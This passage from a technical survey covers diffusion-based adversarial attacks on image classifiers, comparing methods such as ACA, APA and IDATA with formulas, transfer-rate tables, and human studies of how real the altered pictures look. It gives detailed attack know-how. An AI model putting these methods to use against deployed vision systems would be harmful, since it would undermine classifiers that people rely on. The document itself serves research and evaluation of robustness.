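The first term, as usual, falls as the surrogate f does worse on the decoded picture x′. The other two use attention maps from inside the diffusion model. The cross-attention map C records how strongly each region responds to the words of the prompt, such as the name of the object. If four regions have strengths of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the variance is 0.0675, and if all four have 0.25, it is zero. Minimising the variance spreads the response evenly, so the object's region no longer stands out. The diffusion model serves as a second surrogate. It learned to connect words with regions from a very large collection of pictures, so a change that breaks this connection may also mislead classifiers the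 attacker has never seen.

The self-attention maps S and S′, from the original and altered pictures respectively, record how strongly each region responds to every other region. The maps describe the scene's layout, so the third term discourages changes to that layout.

The Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA), also from 2023, inverts the photograph all the way to noise and searches around the resulting latent z_T. It takes signed steps with momentum, so each step also follows the average direction of earlier ones. It keeps every entry of the latent within a fixed distance of its starting value, which is an L-infinity budget on the latent instead of the pixels.

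Computing the exact gradient with respect to z_T requires going back through every denoising step, and ordinary backpropagation keeps the intermediate results of all the steps in memory. ACA avoids this by computing the gradient with respect to the final, denoised latent, multiplying it by a constant ρ, and using the result in place of the exact gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a similar shortcut against defences that round pixel values. The shortcut saves a lot of memory, but it assumes that a change to z_T changes the final latent in roughly the same direction.

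### Guiding every denoising step

An attacker can also leave the starting noise alone and push each step towards a wrong label y′. In the general form that Chen and colleagues give, the random version of a denoising step becomes

z_{t−1} = μ_t + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p(y′ | x̂₀) + σ_t · n

Here μ_t is the result the diffusion model would produce on average, σ_t² is the variance of the fresh noise n, and s sets the strength of the push. The gradient shows which change would make the target classifier more confident in y′. If μ_t is 1.64, the variance is 0.04, the gradient is 3 and s is 1, the push raises the average by 0.12, to 1.76. The push shrinks with the variance, so later steps can remove anything it added that does not look like part of a picture.

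The classifier takes x̂₀, the decoded estimate of the clean image, as input because it was trained on few noisy images and its predictions on them are unreliable.

AdvDiff (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2024) adds this kind of guidance to ordinary denoising. ScoreAdv (2025) also guides the steps, and it brings in visual information from a reference picture using a saliency map, which marks the regions that most affect a classifier's output. NatADiff (Collins, Vice and colleagues, 2026) combines classifier guidance with a prompt that names both the true class and the target class. It also sometimes returns to noisier steps and denoises again, which gives the model more chances to repair damage.

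NatADiff starts from noise and a label, so its pictures have no original to stay close to. However, it can be hard to decide which label is right. If a prompt includes both a cat and a dog, and the picture shows features of both, a classifier that labels it "dog" may not be wrong. A success rate for such an attack is therefore meaningful only if the pictures still belong to the requested class, as was true for Song and colleagues' GAN images.

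*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* distinguishes six roles for a diffusion model, and the first two approaches match two of them. In one, the attacker perturbs the latent of a frozen model, and in the other, a classifier guides a frozen model. Attackers can combine the two approaches, as in the transfer experiment below.

### Diff-PGD, a hybrid with the noise family

Diff-PGD (2023) searches over pixels, as PGD does, but places a diffusion model between the noise and the classifier:

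x_{k+1} = Clip(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(R(x_k)), y)))

The function R adds random noise to the picture and then uses the diffusion model to remove it. Defenders use essentially the same operation to purify pictures, but here the attacker applies it first and keeps only the changes that survive. Clipping keeps x_k within an ordinary pixel budget, but the final picture is R(x_k), which may lie outside that budget. Diff-PGD therefore searches over pixels within a limit, as attacks in the noise family do, and relies on the diffusion model to make the result realistic.

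### A transfer experiment with ten classifiers

In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared most of these approaches with their own attack, APA. They argue that attacks such as ACA fail to keep the picture intact because they pursue two conflicting goals at once. An optimiser that must fool a classifier and stay close to a photograph can always buy more success by giving up some resemblance. APA separates the goals into two stages:

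1. Fine-tune the diffusion model on the one photograph under attack, until it tends to reproduce that photograph even from a disturbed latent. The method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.
2. Change the inverted latent to raise the surrogate's loss, with no further term for resemblance.

In the second stage, APA also guides the last ten denoising steps with the surrogate's gradient. For this gradient, it mixes the estimate of the clean latent with the latent of the original photograph, giving the original more weight at noisier steps. With a_t = 0.64, the original counts for 60% and the estimate for 40%. For the main gradient, with respect to z_T, APA averages the loss over randomly resized, padded and brightened pictures from different steps, so that the attack fits the surrogate less closely.

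APA takes ten steps of 0.04, which can change the latent by at most 0.4, so its budget of 0.4 has no effect. The small number of steps and the fine-tuning limit how much the image changes.

APA comes in two versions. APA-SG skips the gradient through the denoising steps, as ACA does. APA-GC computes it with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. APA-GC inverts the photograph over 10 steps instead of 50 to limit the extra time.

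The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They show the percentage of all pictures that each classifier got wrong, including those it got wrong without an attack. The last three classifiers are transformers, MobileViT-S mixes convolutions with a transformer, and the others are convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues added momentum to Diff-PGD to match the other attacks.

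| Classifier | No attack | Natural Color Fool | Diff-PGD | ACA | APA-SG | APA-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 7.0 | 91.4 | 96.8 | 88.3 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 5.6 | 60.5 | 78.9 | 61.7 | 90.1 | 98.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 75.0 | 61.9 | 89.6 | 97.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 12.1 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 89.0 | 97.6 |
| Inception v3 | 4.8 | 33.6 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 83.4 | 93.5 |
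| EfficientNet-B7 | 8.7 | 32.4 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 77.3 | 91.1 |
| MobileViT-S | 7.8 | 52.6 | 67.5 | 62.6 | 76.7 | 90.9 |
| ViT-B | 8.9 | 36.8 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 58.5 | 75.6 |
| PVT-v2 | 3.6 | 21.7 | 48.5 | 53.2 | 67.6 | 83.7 |
| Swin-B | 3.5 | 19.8 | 26.5 | 51.9 | 45.7 | 63.8 |
| Average without surrogate | 6.8 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 59.5 | 75.3 | 88.0 |

Diff-PGD and ACA have similar averages, but ACA's results varied far less from one classifier to another. Diff-PGD did better on networks that resemble the surrogate, such as ResNet-152, and much worse on ViT-B and Swin-B. Shaar and colleagues found the same contrast between P2FA, which searches over pixels, and their own method, which searches over an autoencoder's latent code.

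APA-GC came first on every classifier. APA-SG came second on all of them except Swin-B, which ACA fooled more often, and the same happened with two of the three other surrogates. Across the four surrogates, APA-GC's average transfer rate was 16 to 33 percentage points higher than ACA's. APA-GC beat APA-SG by 12 points on average, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its more precise gradient. However, the two versions also differ in how many steps they invert, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's effect.

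APA's lead came from adding guided steps and an averaged loss to its two-stage design. Without them, APA-SG's transfer rate from ResNet-50 was 48.3%, below ACA's 59.5%. The guided steps alone raised it to 54.9%, the averaged loss alone to 62.4%, and both together to 75.3%. Fine-tuning the model on the photograph presumably makes it more faithful but also harder to attack, and the other two components more than make up for that difficulty.

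### How far the pictures drift

Among the quality scores from the same experiment, SSIM and the CLIP score, like LPIPS, compare an adversarial picture with the original. SSIM compares their local structure, and the CLIP score compares the features that a large model of pictures and text extracts from each. Identical pictures score 1 on both and 0 on LPIPS. NIMA predicts how attractive people would find a picture, without using the original. The average transfer rates again use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

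| Attack | Transfer rate | LPIPS | SSIM | CLIP | NIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.99 |
| cAdv | 32.0 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 4.85 |
| Natural Color Fool | 41.9 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 4.97 |
| Diff-PGD | 57.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 4.69 |
| ACA | 59.5 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 5.38 |
| APA-SG | 75.3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 5.29 |
| APA-GC | 88.0 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 5.39 |
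| APA-GC, changing the prompt | 62.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 5.22 |

ACA's pictures were the least faithful to the originals by SSIM and CLIP, but they scored higher on NIMA than the untouched photographs. Diffusion models tend to make ordinary snapshots look more polished, and the fine-tuned model raised the NIMA score from 4.99 to 5.13 even without an attack. NIMA therefore doesn't measure whether an attack preserved the photograph.

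APA stayed closer to the original image than ACA in all three comparisons, but the recolouring attack cAdv stayed closer than APA-GC in all three. The diffusion attack in the table that stayed closest to the original changes the numerical representation of the prompt instead of the latent. It transferred slightly better than ACA, but far less well than the version that changes the latent.

Chen and colleagues' example pictures clearly show the drift. ACA added a second aircraft to one photograph and redrew the surroundings of a van, a tank and a motorcyclist. The two versions of APA kept the layout but distorted a brick wall and left scribble-like marks on a racetrack. DiffAttack stayed close to the originals, but its attacks were weaker.

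Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, also measured more drift from ACA than from DiffAttack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA and DiffAttack had nearly equal transfer rates (60.5% and 60.9%), but ACA's LPIPS was 0.378 and DiffAttack's was 0.137. Much of this gap in LPIPS probably comes from how far back each attack inverts the photograph, since early denoising steps set a picture's structure and late steps set its details.

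Another common score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Pan and colleagues measured 62.6 for DiffAttack and 76.6 for ACA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Chen and colleagues measured 65.4 for DiffAttack and 64.8 for ACA, averaged over several surrogates. Unaltered pictures scored 57.8 in both tests. The choice of surrogate cannot explain the 12-point difference for ACA, because ACA scored above 76 with all four surrogates in Pan and colleagues' test. The two groups evidently ran ACA differently, so small differences in FID between papers mean little.

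### Leaving out the denoising

Some of the drift comes from the autoencoder rather than from diffusion. Shaar and colleagues' Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, with no denoising steps. In their test, encoding and decoding a photograph without any attack gave an LPIPS of 0.118, compared with 0.124 for the full DiffAttack and 0.235 for LTA. By this measure, most of DiffAttack's visible change may come from the autoencoder. Khine and colleagues avoid this error by adding only the difference between two decoded pictures to the photograph. The same correction would suit these attacks.

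Omitting the denoising saves time. On one V100 graphics processor, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack took 68 seconds per picture and LTA took 38. P2FA, the strongest of the noise attacks in the comparison, took 23 seconds, and a fast relative of FGSM took half a second.

The quality scores also cast doubt on LTA's stated pixel budget of 16/255. Shaar and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of

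10^(−22.26/20) = 0.077, or about 20/255

A root-mean-square change cannot exceed the largest change, so many pixels must have gone beyond the budget. The penalty meant to enforce the budget was evidently weak. Setting the budget anywhere between 4/255 and 32/255 hardly affected the success rate. The autoencoder alone accounts for a change of about 13/255, and P2FA's pictures changed by about 11/255. LTA's change was about 29/255 with VGG-16 as the surrogate, which is also where it had its largest lead over the noise attacks. Part of LTA's advantage in transfer may therefore come simply from making larger changes.

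LTA regularly smooths the change to the latent code, which lowers its success rate but keeps the image perceptually closer to the original. Without smoothing, the average success rate, including the surrogate model, rose from 89.9% to 98.2%, and LPIPS rose from 0.235 to 0.381.

### Using less memory

The trouble with backpropagation through a diffusion model is that it needs the latent from every step. Pan and colleagues avoid storing these latents by making the steps reversible. Their attack, IDATA, runs two copies of the latent side by side and updates each with the help of the other. A simplified version, with numbers p and q in place of the latents and squaring in place of the network, shows why this works:

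p′ = p + q², then q′ = q + p′²

If p = 1 and q = 2, then p′ = 5 and q′ = 27. These results alone are enough to recover the earlier values exactly: q = 27 − 25 = 2 and p = 5 − 4 = 1. The attack can therefore recompute each earlier latent during the backward pass, so the memory for latents does not grow with the number of steps. The method builds on EDICT, an earlier technique for exact inversion, and also avoids the accumulated errors of DDIM inversion.

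In Pan and colleagues' test, peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, and the average success rate barely changed (67.3% compared with 67.1%). ACA's shortcut also saves memory, but it only approximates the gradient. IDATA does more computation to get the exact gradient.

IDATA's other change is to alter only the coarse structure of the latent. A wavelet transform splits neighbouring values into averages and differences. For example, the pair 6 and 2 has an average of 4, with one value 2 above it and the other 2 below. Raising the average to 5 gives 7 and 3, which preserves the contrast. IDATA adds its change to the averages of 2 by 2 blocks and leaves all the differences unchanged.

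In Pan and colleagues' own results, this restriction improved appearance but not transfer, though they present it as a way to improve both. It lowered LPIPS from 0.162 to 0.143, but also lowered the success rate from 67.1% to 64.4%. LTA's smoothing, which also made the change coarser, had the same two effects. Coarse changes seem to be less visible, but neither test shows that they transfer better once an attack already works in the latent space.

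IDATA transfers only slightly better than the attacks it was compared with. For each of four surrogates, its average success rate on other classifiers was less than two percentage points above the best rival's. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA reached 62.7%, against 60.9% for DiffAttack, and its LPIPS was slightly better, at 0.133. The comparison did not include APA.

### Asking the target during denoising

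All the transfer attacks depend on a surrogate that resembles the target. Chen and colleagues query the target instead of using a surrogate, so their attack needs the target's probabilities but not its weights. The attack inverts a photograph over five steps, then updates the latent before the first denoising step and after each one, for a total of six updates.

For each update, the attack has to estimate a gradient that it can't compute. In the best of six versions, it tries small random changes u₁ to u_q and averages them according to their effect:

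ĝ = (1/q) · Σ [(S(z + ηu_k) − S(z)) / η] · u_k

S(z) is the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to the most likely wrong label, and η is a small number. If adding 0.01 times a random direction raises S by 0.02, that direction enters the average with a weight of 2. A direction that lowers S gets a negative weight. In each update, the attack then moves each entry of the latent by at most 0.1, following the sign of the corresponding entry of ĝ. Denoising continues afterwards, so the diffusion model can smooth over each change.

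Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures and eleven classifiers. They report the classifiers' accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. For the transfer attacks, they averaged each target's accuracy across attacks that used each of the other models as the surrogate.

| Attack | Queries per picture | Accuracy left (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4 | 57.8 |
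| Natural Color Fool | 0 | 58.4 | 67.6 |
| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4 | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | 0 | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| APA-SG | 0 | 28.0 | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| Queries, no guidance | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Queries, no guidance | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Queries, guided towards the runner-up label | about 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

APA-GC is again the strongest transfer attack, but it has the worst FID of the unrestricted attacks, a weakness that did not show up in Jiang and colleagues' scores. With 720 queries, the new attack reduced accuracy more than APA-GC did and barely raised the FID above that of the unaltered pictures. The comparison is unequal because a transfer attacker needs no access to the target's probabilities, but it shows how much of the drift in transfer attacks comes from having to fool many possible classifiers instead of one known target.

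The guided version adds s · [ε(c′) − ε(∅)] to the noise prediction, where c′ is a prompt for the currently most probable wrong label. This pulls the picture towards that class, and the higher FID reflects the change. The pull alone has little effect. With a milder s and no updates from queries, ResNet-50 still classified 85.2% of the pictures correctly.

The search method matters at least as much as the diffusion model. With 720 queries each, a version based on Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, left accuracy at 24.1%, while a version that changes one number of the latent at a time left it at 70.8%.

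Spreading the queries over the denoising steps also made the attack faster. Updating the latent during denoising took 6 seconds per picture and left ResNet-50 with 21.8% accuracy. An alternative that used all 360 queries on the starting latent, and completed the denoising for each query, took 40 seconds and left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy. The alternative's FID was slightly lower, by about one point, because it applied its limit of 0.1 once instead of six times.

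Chen and colleagues also adapted Latent-HSJA, which uses only the classifier's labels, to the diffusion model. The attack reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries, but only to 45.2% with 7,200. It appeared weaker with more queries because they brought its pictures closer to the originals and to the border between two labels. Saving the pictures with 8 bits per colour value then returned many of them to their original label. Carlini and Wagner had addressed this problem with a further search after rounding.

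## How real the images look to people

Studies of how real adversarial images look ask at least three different questions:

- Does a person who sees the image beside the original notice a difference?
- Does the image look modified when a person sees it alone?
- Does it look like a photograph?

People's answers about the same image can differ depending on whether they are asked if it matches the original, if it looks modified, or if it looks like a photograph. If an attacker turns a red car blue, the change is obvious beside the original, but someone who sees only the blue car has no reason to be suspicious. A photograph turned grey may look modified but still look like a photograph.

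### What the automatic scores measure

Norms, SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, so they address only the first question. A norm doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged across the pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 0.4 and 0.6. Brightening both by 0.1 gives 0.5 and 0.7, which preserves the edge between them. Setting both to 0.5 erases the edge. The two changes have the same L-infinity norm (0.1) and the same L2 norm (0.14).

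SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a patch is

SSIM = 2mm′/(m² + m′²) · 2c/(s² + s′²)

where m and m′ are the average values of the patch before and after the change, s² and s′² are the variances, and c is the covariance. The brightened pair scores 0.98 and the flattened pair 0. In its original form, SSIM uses only grey levels, so it can miss a change of colour.

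LPIPS compares two images using a network's internal features. At each position, it scales each image's feature vector to length 1, then measures the L2 distance between the two vectors. Features of (3, 4) in one image and (6, 8) in the other both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance is zero. If the second image has (4, 3) instead, the distance is 0.28. The full score combines the distances from all positions and layers, and the standard version also uses weights fitted to people's judgements.

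FID, by contrast, is a Fréchet distance between two sets of images. For a single feature with means m and m′ and standard deviations s and s′, this distance is

(m − m′)² + (s − s′)²

With many features, covariance matrices replace the standard deviations. FID takes its features from an Inception network. A low distance doesn't show that any particular image looks right. For example, if an attack changes one image's feature from 1 to 3 and another's from 3 to 1, the distance stays at zero.

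### Norms and features as a stand-in for perception

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested whether Lp-norms match what people see. According to *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), they showed that a small norm of the difference between two images is neither necessary nor sufficient for them to look alike. For example, shifting a whole image slightly can produce a large norm even though the image looks almost the same, while erasing an edge can visibly change the image and still produce a small norm.

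Sharif and colleagues covered only the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. A follow-up, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), tested other norms, as well as SSIM and network features, on smaller changes, and advised against using any of them to define a "small change". Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, half of them because earlier papers had.

LPIPS did much better in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). Participants saw an original and an adversarial image for one second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks, including noise, the stAdv warp and ReColorAdv, each at three strengths. Across attacks, the share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with average LPIPS. Because this correlation is between averages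 for whole attacks, it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict which of two images from the same attack has the more visible change.

LPIPS is also a neural network, so attackers can fool it. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small for people to see often reverse which of two images such a metric scores as closer to a reference.

### How SCOOTER tests an attack

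SCOOTER, the study whose definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires imperceptibility, asks the second question. Fazlija and colleagues published it in July 2025 and later revised it. They invited about 600 people through the recruitment site Prolific, of whom 346 passed every check and completed the study. Each participant went through three stages:

1. **Colour vision.** Participants look for digits in five test images. A single mistake excludes them.
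2. **Comprehension.** They read what counts as a modification, then pick the modified image in each of six pairs. They need at least five right.
3. **Rating.** They rate 106 images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

The 106 images were 50 photographs, 50 adversarial images from a single attack and six attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted images, and the other three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two checks. They drew the photographs and the adversarial images independently, so participants saw, on average, fewer than one picture in both its original and adversarial versions.

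All the attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L-infinity noise of 4/255. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this classifier labelled correctly with high confidence. Each photograph showed only one ImageNet object and had no watermark, filter or other visible alteration.

### A test for sameness

When an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two averages, the averages may be the same or the study may have been too small. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points in either direction.

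For example, suppose real photographs score 0.05 points higher than adversarial images, with a standard error of 0.05. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, which is within the margin, so the attack passes. With a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.30, which extends beyond the margin, so the attack fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

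To choose the margin, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs varied most in the hue-shift experiment, from 0.75 to 1.11, so a margin of 0.2 roughly covers chance differences between groups.

### All six attacks failed

The table shows the share of the 2,966 photographs on which each attack fooled the classifier. It also shows the average ratings of the successful adversarial images and of the real photographs.

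| Attack | Success rate (%) | Adversarial images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. A failed equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that two sets of images look different, but here the p-values for the upper limit were all about 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would show that the gaps are significantly larger than 0.2.

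Newer methods didn't always produce more realistic images. The hue shift, the simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack, though it often gave images a greyish tint. Natural Color Fool put strong colours across the whole image, and cAdv left distinct patches. DiffAttack produced unnaturally smooth textures and damaged written text.

The first two questions need separate answers because ACA's images differed more from the originals than DiffAttack's did, yet looked more real to people who saw the images alone.

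The ratings of the real photographs also varied between experiments. They were lowest in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, where participants also spent longer on each image, about 8 seconds instead of 6 or 7. People apparently became more suspicious of every image when the adversarial ones were harder to recognise. The gap between two attacks' ratings therefore depends partly on how participants judged the real photographs, and Fazlija and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences.

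### AdvPP

AdvPP, which Zhang, Zhang and Wischik published in 2024, treats an attack as drawing images from a probability distribution:

p(x′) ∝ p_victim(x′) · p_distance(x′)

The first factor is large when the classifier's loss for a chosen wrong label is small. The second comes from a generative model and is large when x′ keeps the meaning of the original photograph. In SCOOTER, the generative model was a diffusion model fine-tuned on that photograph.

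Suppose three candidate images have first factors of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9, and second factors of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01. Their products are 0.009, 0.06 and 0.009, so AdvPP is most likely to draw the second candidate, which fools the classifier moderately well and still resembles the photograph. Most of the changes AdvPP made in SCOOTER were slightly sharper edges and deformed backgrounds.

AdvPP's lead is hard to interpret because it succeeded on only about 241 photographs. These may be the ones that needed only a small change. If AdvPP had to fool the classifier as often as Natural Color Fool did, it would probably need more visible changes.

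Fazlija and colleagues concluded that success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how real the images look. Their averages suggest a trade-off instead. The rank correlation between success rate and the rating of the adversarial images is −0.83 across the six attacks, although six are too few to establish a pattern. A seventh experiment fits the same trend, using GA-DMI-FSA, which builds images on several surrogates and keeps the change as small as it can. Only 3.6% of its images fooled the classifier, and the gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's.

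### Why the automatic scores preferred Natural Color Fool

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six attacks by eight automatic scores. For each score, the best attack got five points and the worst none. Natural Color Fool came first with 31 of 40 points, although people rated its images the least real. The table includes its Fréchet distance, computed from DINOv2 features, and the approximate number of images used for each result.

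| Attack | Images | Fréchet distance | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | 147 | 31 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 21 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 11 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 19 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 422 | 1,329 | 21 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 17 |

One likely reason is that recolouring keeps the shapes and layout that DINOv2's features mainly describe, but this can't explain why the other two colour attacks have much higher distances. The number of images probably matters more, since attacks with fewer images have higher Fréchet distances, except for cAdv.

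A small set of images can have a high Fréchet distance even if the images are unaltered. Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 10 and 10 in four photographs, and an attack succeeds only on the first two, without changing the feature. The mean and the standard deviation both fall from 5 to 0, so the distance is 5² + 5² = 50. Natural Color Fool succeeded on nearly all the photographs, so its set contained almost the same scenes as the reference set, while AdvPP's set contained only 8% of them. Small sets also give poor estimates of the covariances between many features, which tends to raise the distance further.

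Two of the other scores, recall and coverage, measure the share of reference images that have a similar adversarial image, so they also favour large sets of adversarial images. Fooling the classifier so often therefore helped Natural Color Fool in the ranking. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs for every attack.

Scores for individual images avoid this problem, but they didn't match people's ratings well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 scores that compare an image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. TOPIQ, a learned quality score, did best overall. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 is compatible with these results because they compared averages across attacks and strengths and asked people about visible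 differences from the original.

### GPT-4o as a screen

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues tried a cheaper check. They had GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, rate each image on the same scale as the participants, with instructions based on theirs. Rating 2,966 images this way would have cost about $4.90.

| Images | People's average rating | GPT-4o's average rating | GPT-4o's correct ratings (%) |
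|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4 |

A rating counts as correct if it is positive for a real photograph or negative for an adversarial image. GPT-4o recognised most of the images from four attacks as adversarial but missed more than two thirds of AdvPP's. A researcher could use it to reject an attack with obvious flaws, but a positive average from GPT-4o doesn't mean that the images will fool people.

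GPT-4o's average ratings are more informative than the percentages suggest. It rated real photographs 1.31 points higher than AdvPP's images on average, while people rated them 1.11 points higher. Comparing an attack's average with that of real photographs would have shown that AdvPP's images look less real, even though most of them got positive ratings.

### How far SCOOTER's results apply

The choice of classifier may have made the images from every attack look worse. Adversarial training blocks many small changes, and the classifier recognised the original photographs with high confidence, so the attacks probably needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary classifier. Fazlija and colleagues tried to address this by testing the attacked images on four ordinary classifiers. Within each attack, the number of classifiers an image fooled barely correlated with its rating. But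 all these images came from attacks on the robust classifier, so the test can't show how images from attacks on an ordinary one would have looked.

An earlier study of cAdv suggests the difference could be large. Bhattad and colleagues showed 598 workers pairs of original and adversarial images for three seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose cAdv's image 47.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and tAdv's 43.3%. In SCOOTER, however, cAdv's images were among the easiest to recognise. The classifier may be one reason for the gap, but SCOOTER's participants also had unlimited time and had just practised finding modifications.

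SCOOTER told participants to count filters, grey pictures and unnatural colours as modifications. Someone could therefore give a recoloured image a low rating, "definitely modified", while accepting it as a real photograph that someone had edited for fun. Outside a study, people who aren't looking for modifications would probably notice fewer. The participants were relatively young, with a median age of 29, and people from South Africa were overrepresented.

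None of the six main attacks added noise within a pixel budget, so SCOOTER can't show whether images with added noise look more real than images altered by recolouring or diffusion.

### How visible noise is at different budgets

Other studies have measured how visible noise is, but with different tasks. The table shows the percentage of noisy images or pairs that participants identified at each L-infinity budget.

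| Study | Task | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Say whether two images shown in turn differ | 7 | 11 | 39 | – |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) | Compare a face photograph with its noisy version | – | 35.0 | 60.8 | 88.3 |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) | Label a single image "perturbed" or "clean" | – | – | 27.4 | 42 |

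In the first study, participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so noise of 2/255 was barely more noticeable than no change. At the common budget of 8/255, people noticed the noise in roughly 25% to 60% of cases, depending on the study. Noise of 16/255, a budget many transfer attacks use, can be easy to see beside the original.

The two newer studies attacked models other than image classifiers. The 2025 noise is meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face from a few photographs. Its designers describe the 35% of correct answers at 4/255 as chance level, but guessing between two images would give 50%. The 2026 noise targets vision-language models. Its low detection rates are hard to judge without knowing how often participants called clean images "perturbed", because people who rarely give that answer will miss most noise.

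Attacks with the same budget can produce noise that is more or less visible. In a second experiment from the 2026 study, ten participants saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. These percentages show only how the attacks compare with each other, because participants had to pick half the images however visible the noise was.

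The background also affects how visible noise is, because texture in a busy photograph can hide noise that would stand out against a plain surface. *Hide and Seek* (2022) found average detection rates for noise between 49% and 61% across three experiments, but images with a simple object on a clean background were easy to detect under most attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues also roughly compared the families. They set the strengths of their attacks so that noise, warps and recolouring were about equally visible, then used each attack on a classifier trained against it. Among the five existing attacks, L2 noise fooled its classifier most often for a given visibility. The comparison included no latent-space attacks.

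### Noise in a brief glance

Visible noise can mislead people about what an image shows when they see it only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut visual processing short. In each session, participants chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The noise had a budget of 32/255, which was large enough to notice, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the image the same label.

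Elsayed and colleagues made the noise using ten networks, with an added layer that blurred the image toward its edges, as the eye does. As a control, they turned the same noise upside down before adding it to the image, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the image.

In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial images than on unaltered ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on adversarial images than on images with the noise turned upside down. Lower image quality can therefore explain only part of the effect. In another test, participants had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an image of something else, such as an aeroplane, with noise that pushed networks towards one of the two labels. They chose that label significantly more than half the time.

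## What the change means in each family

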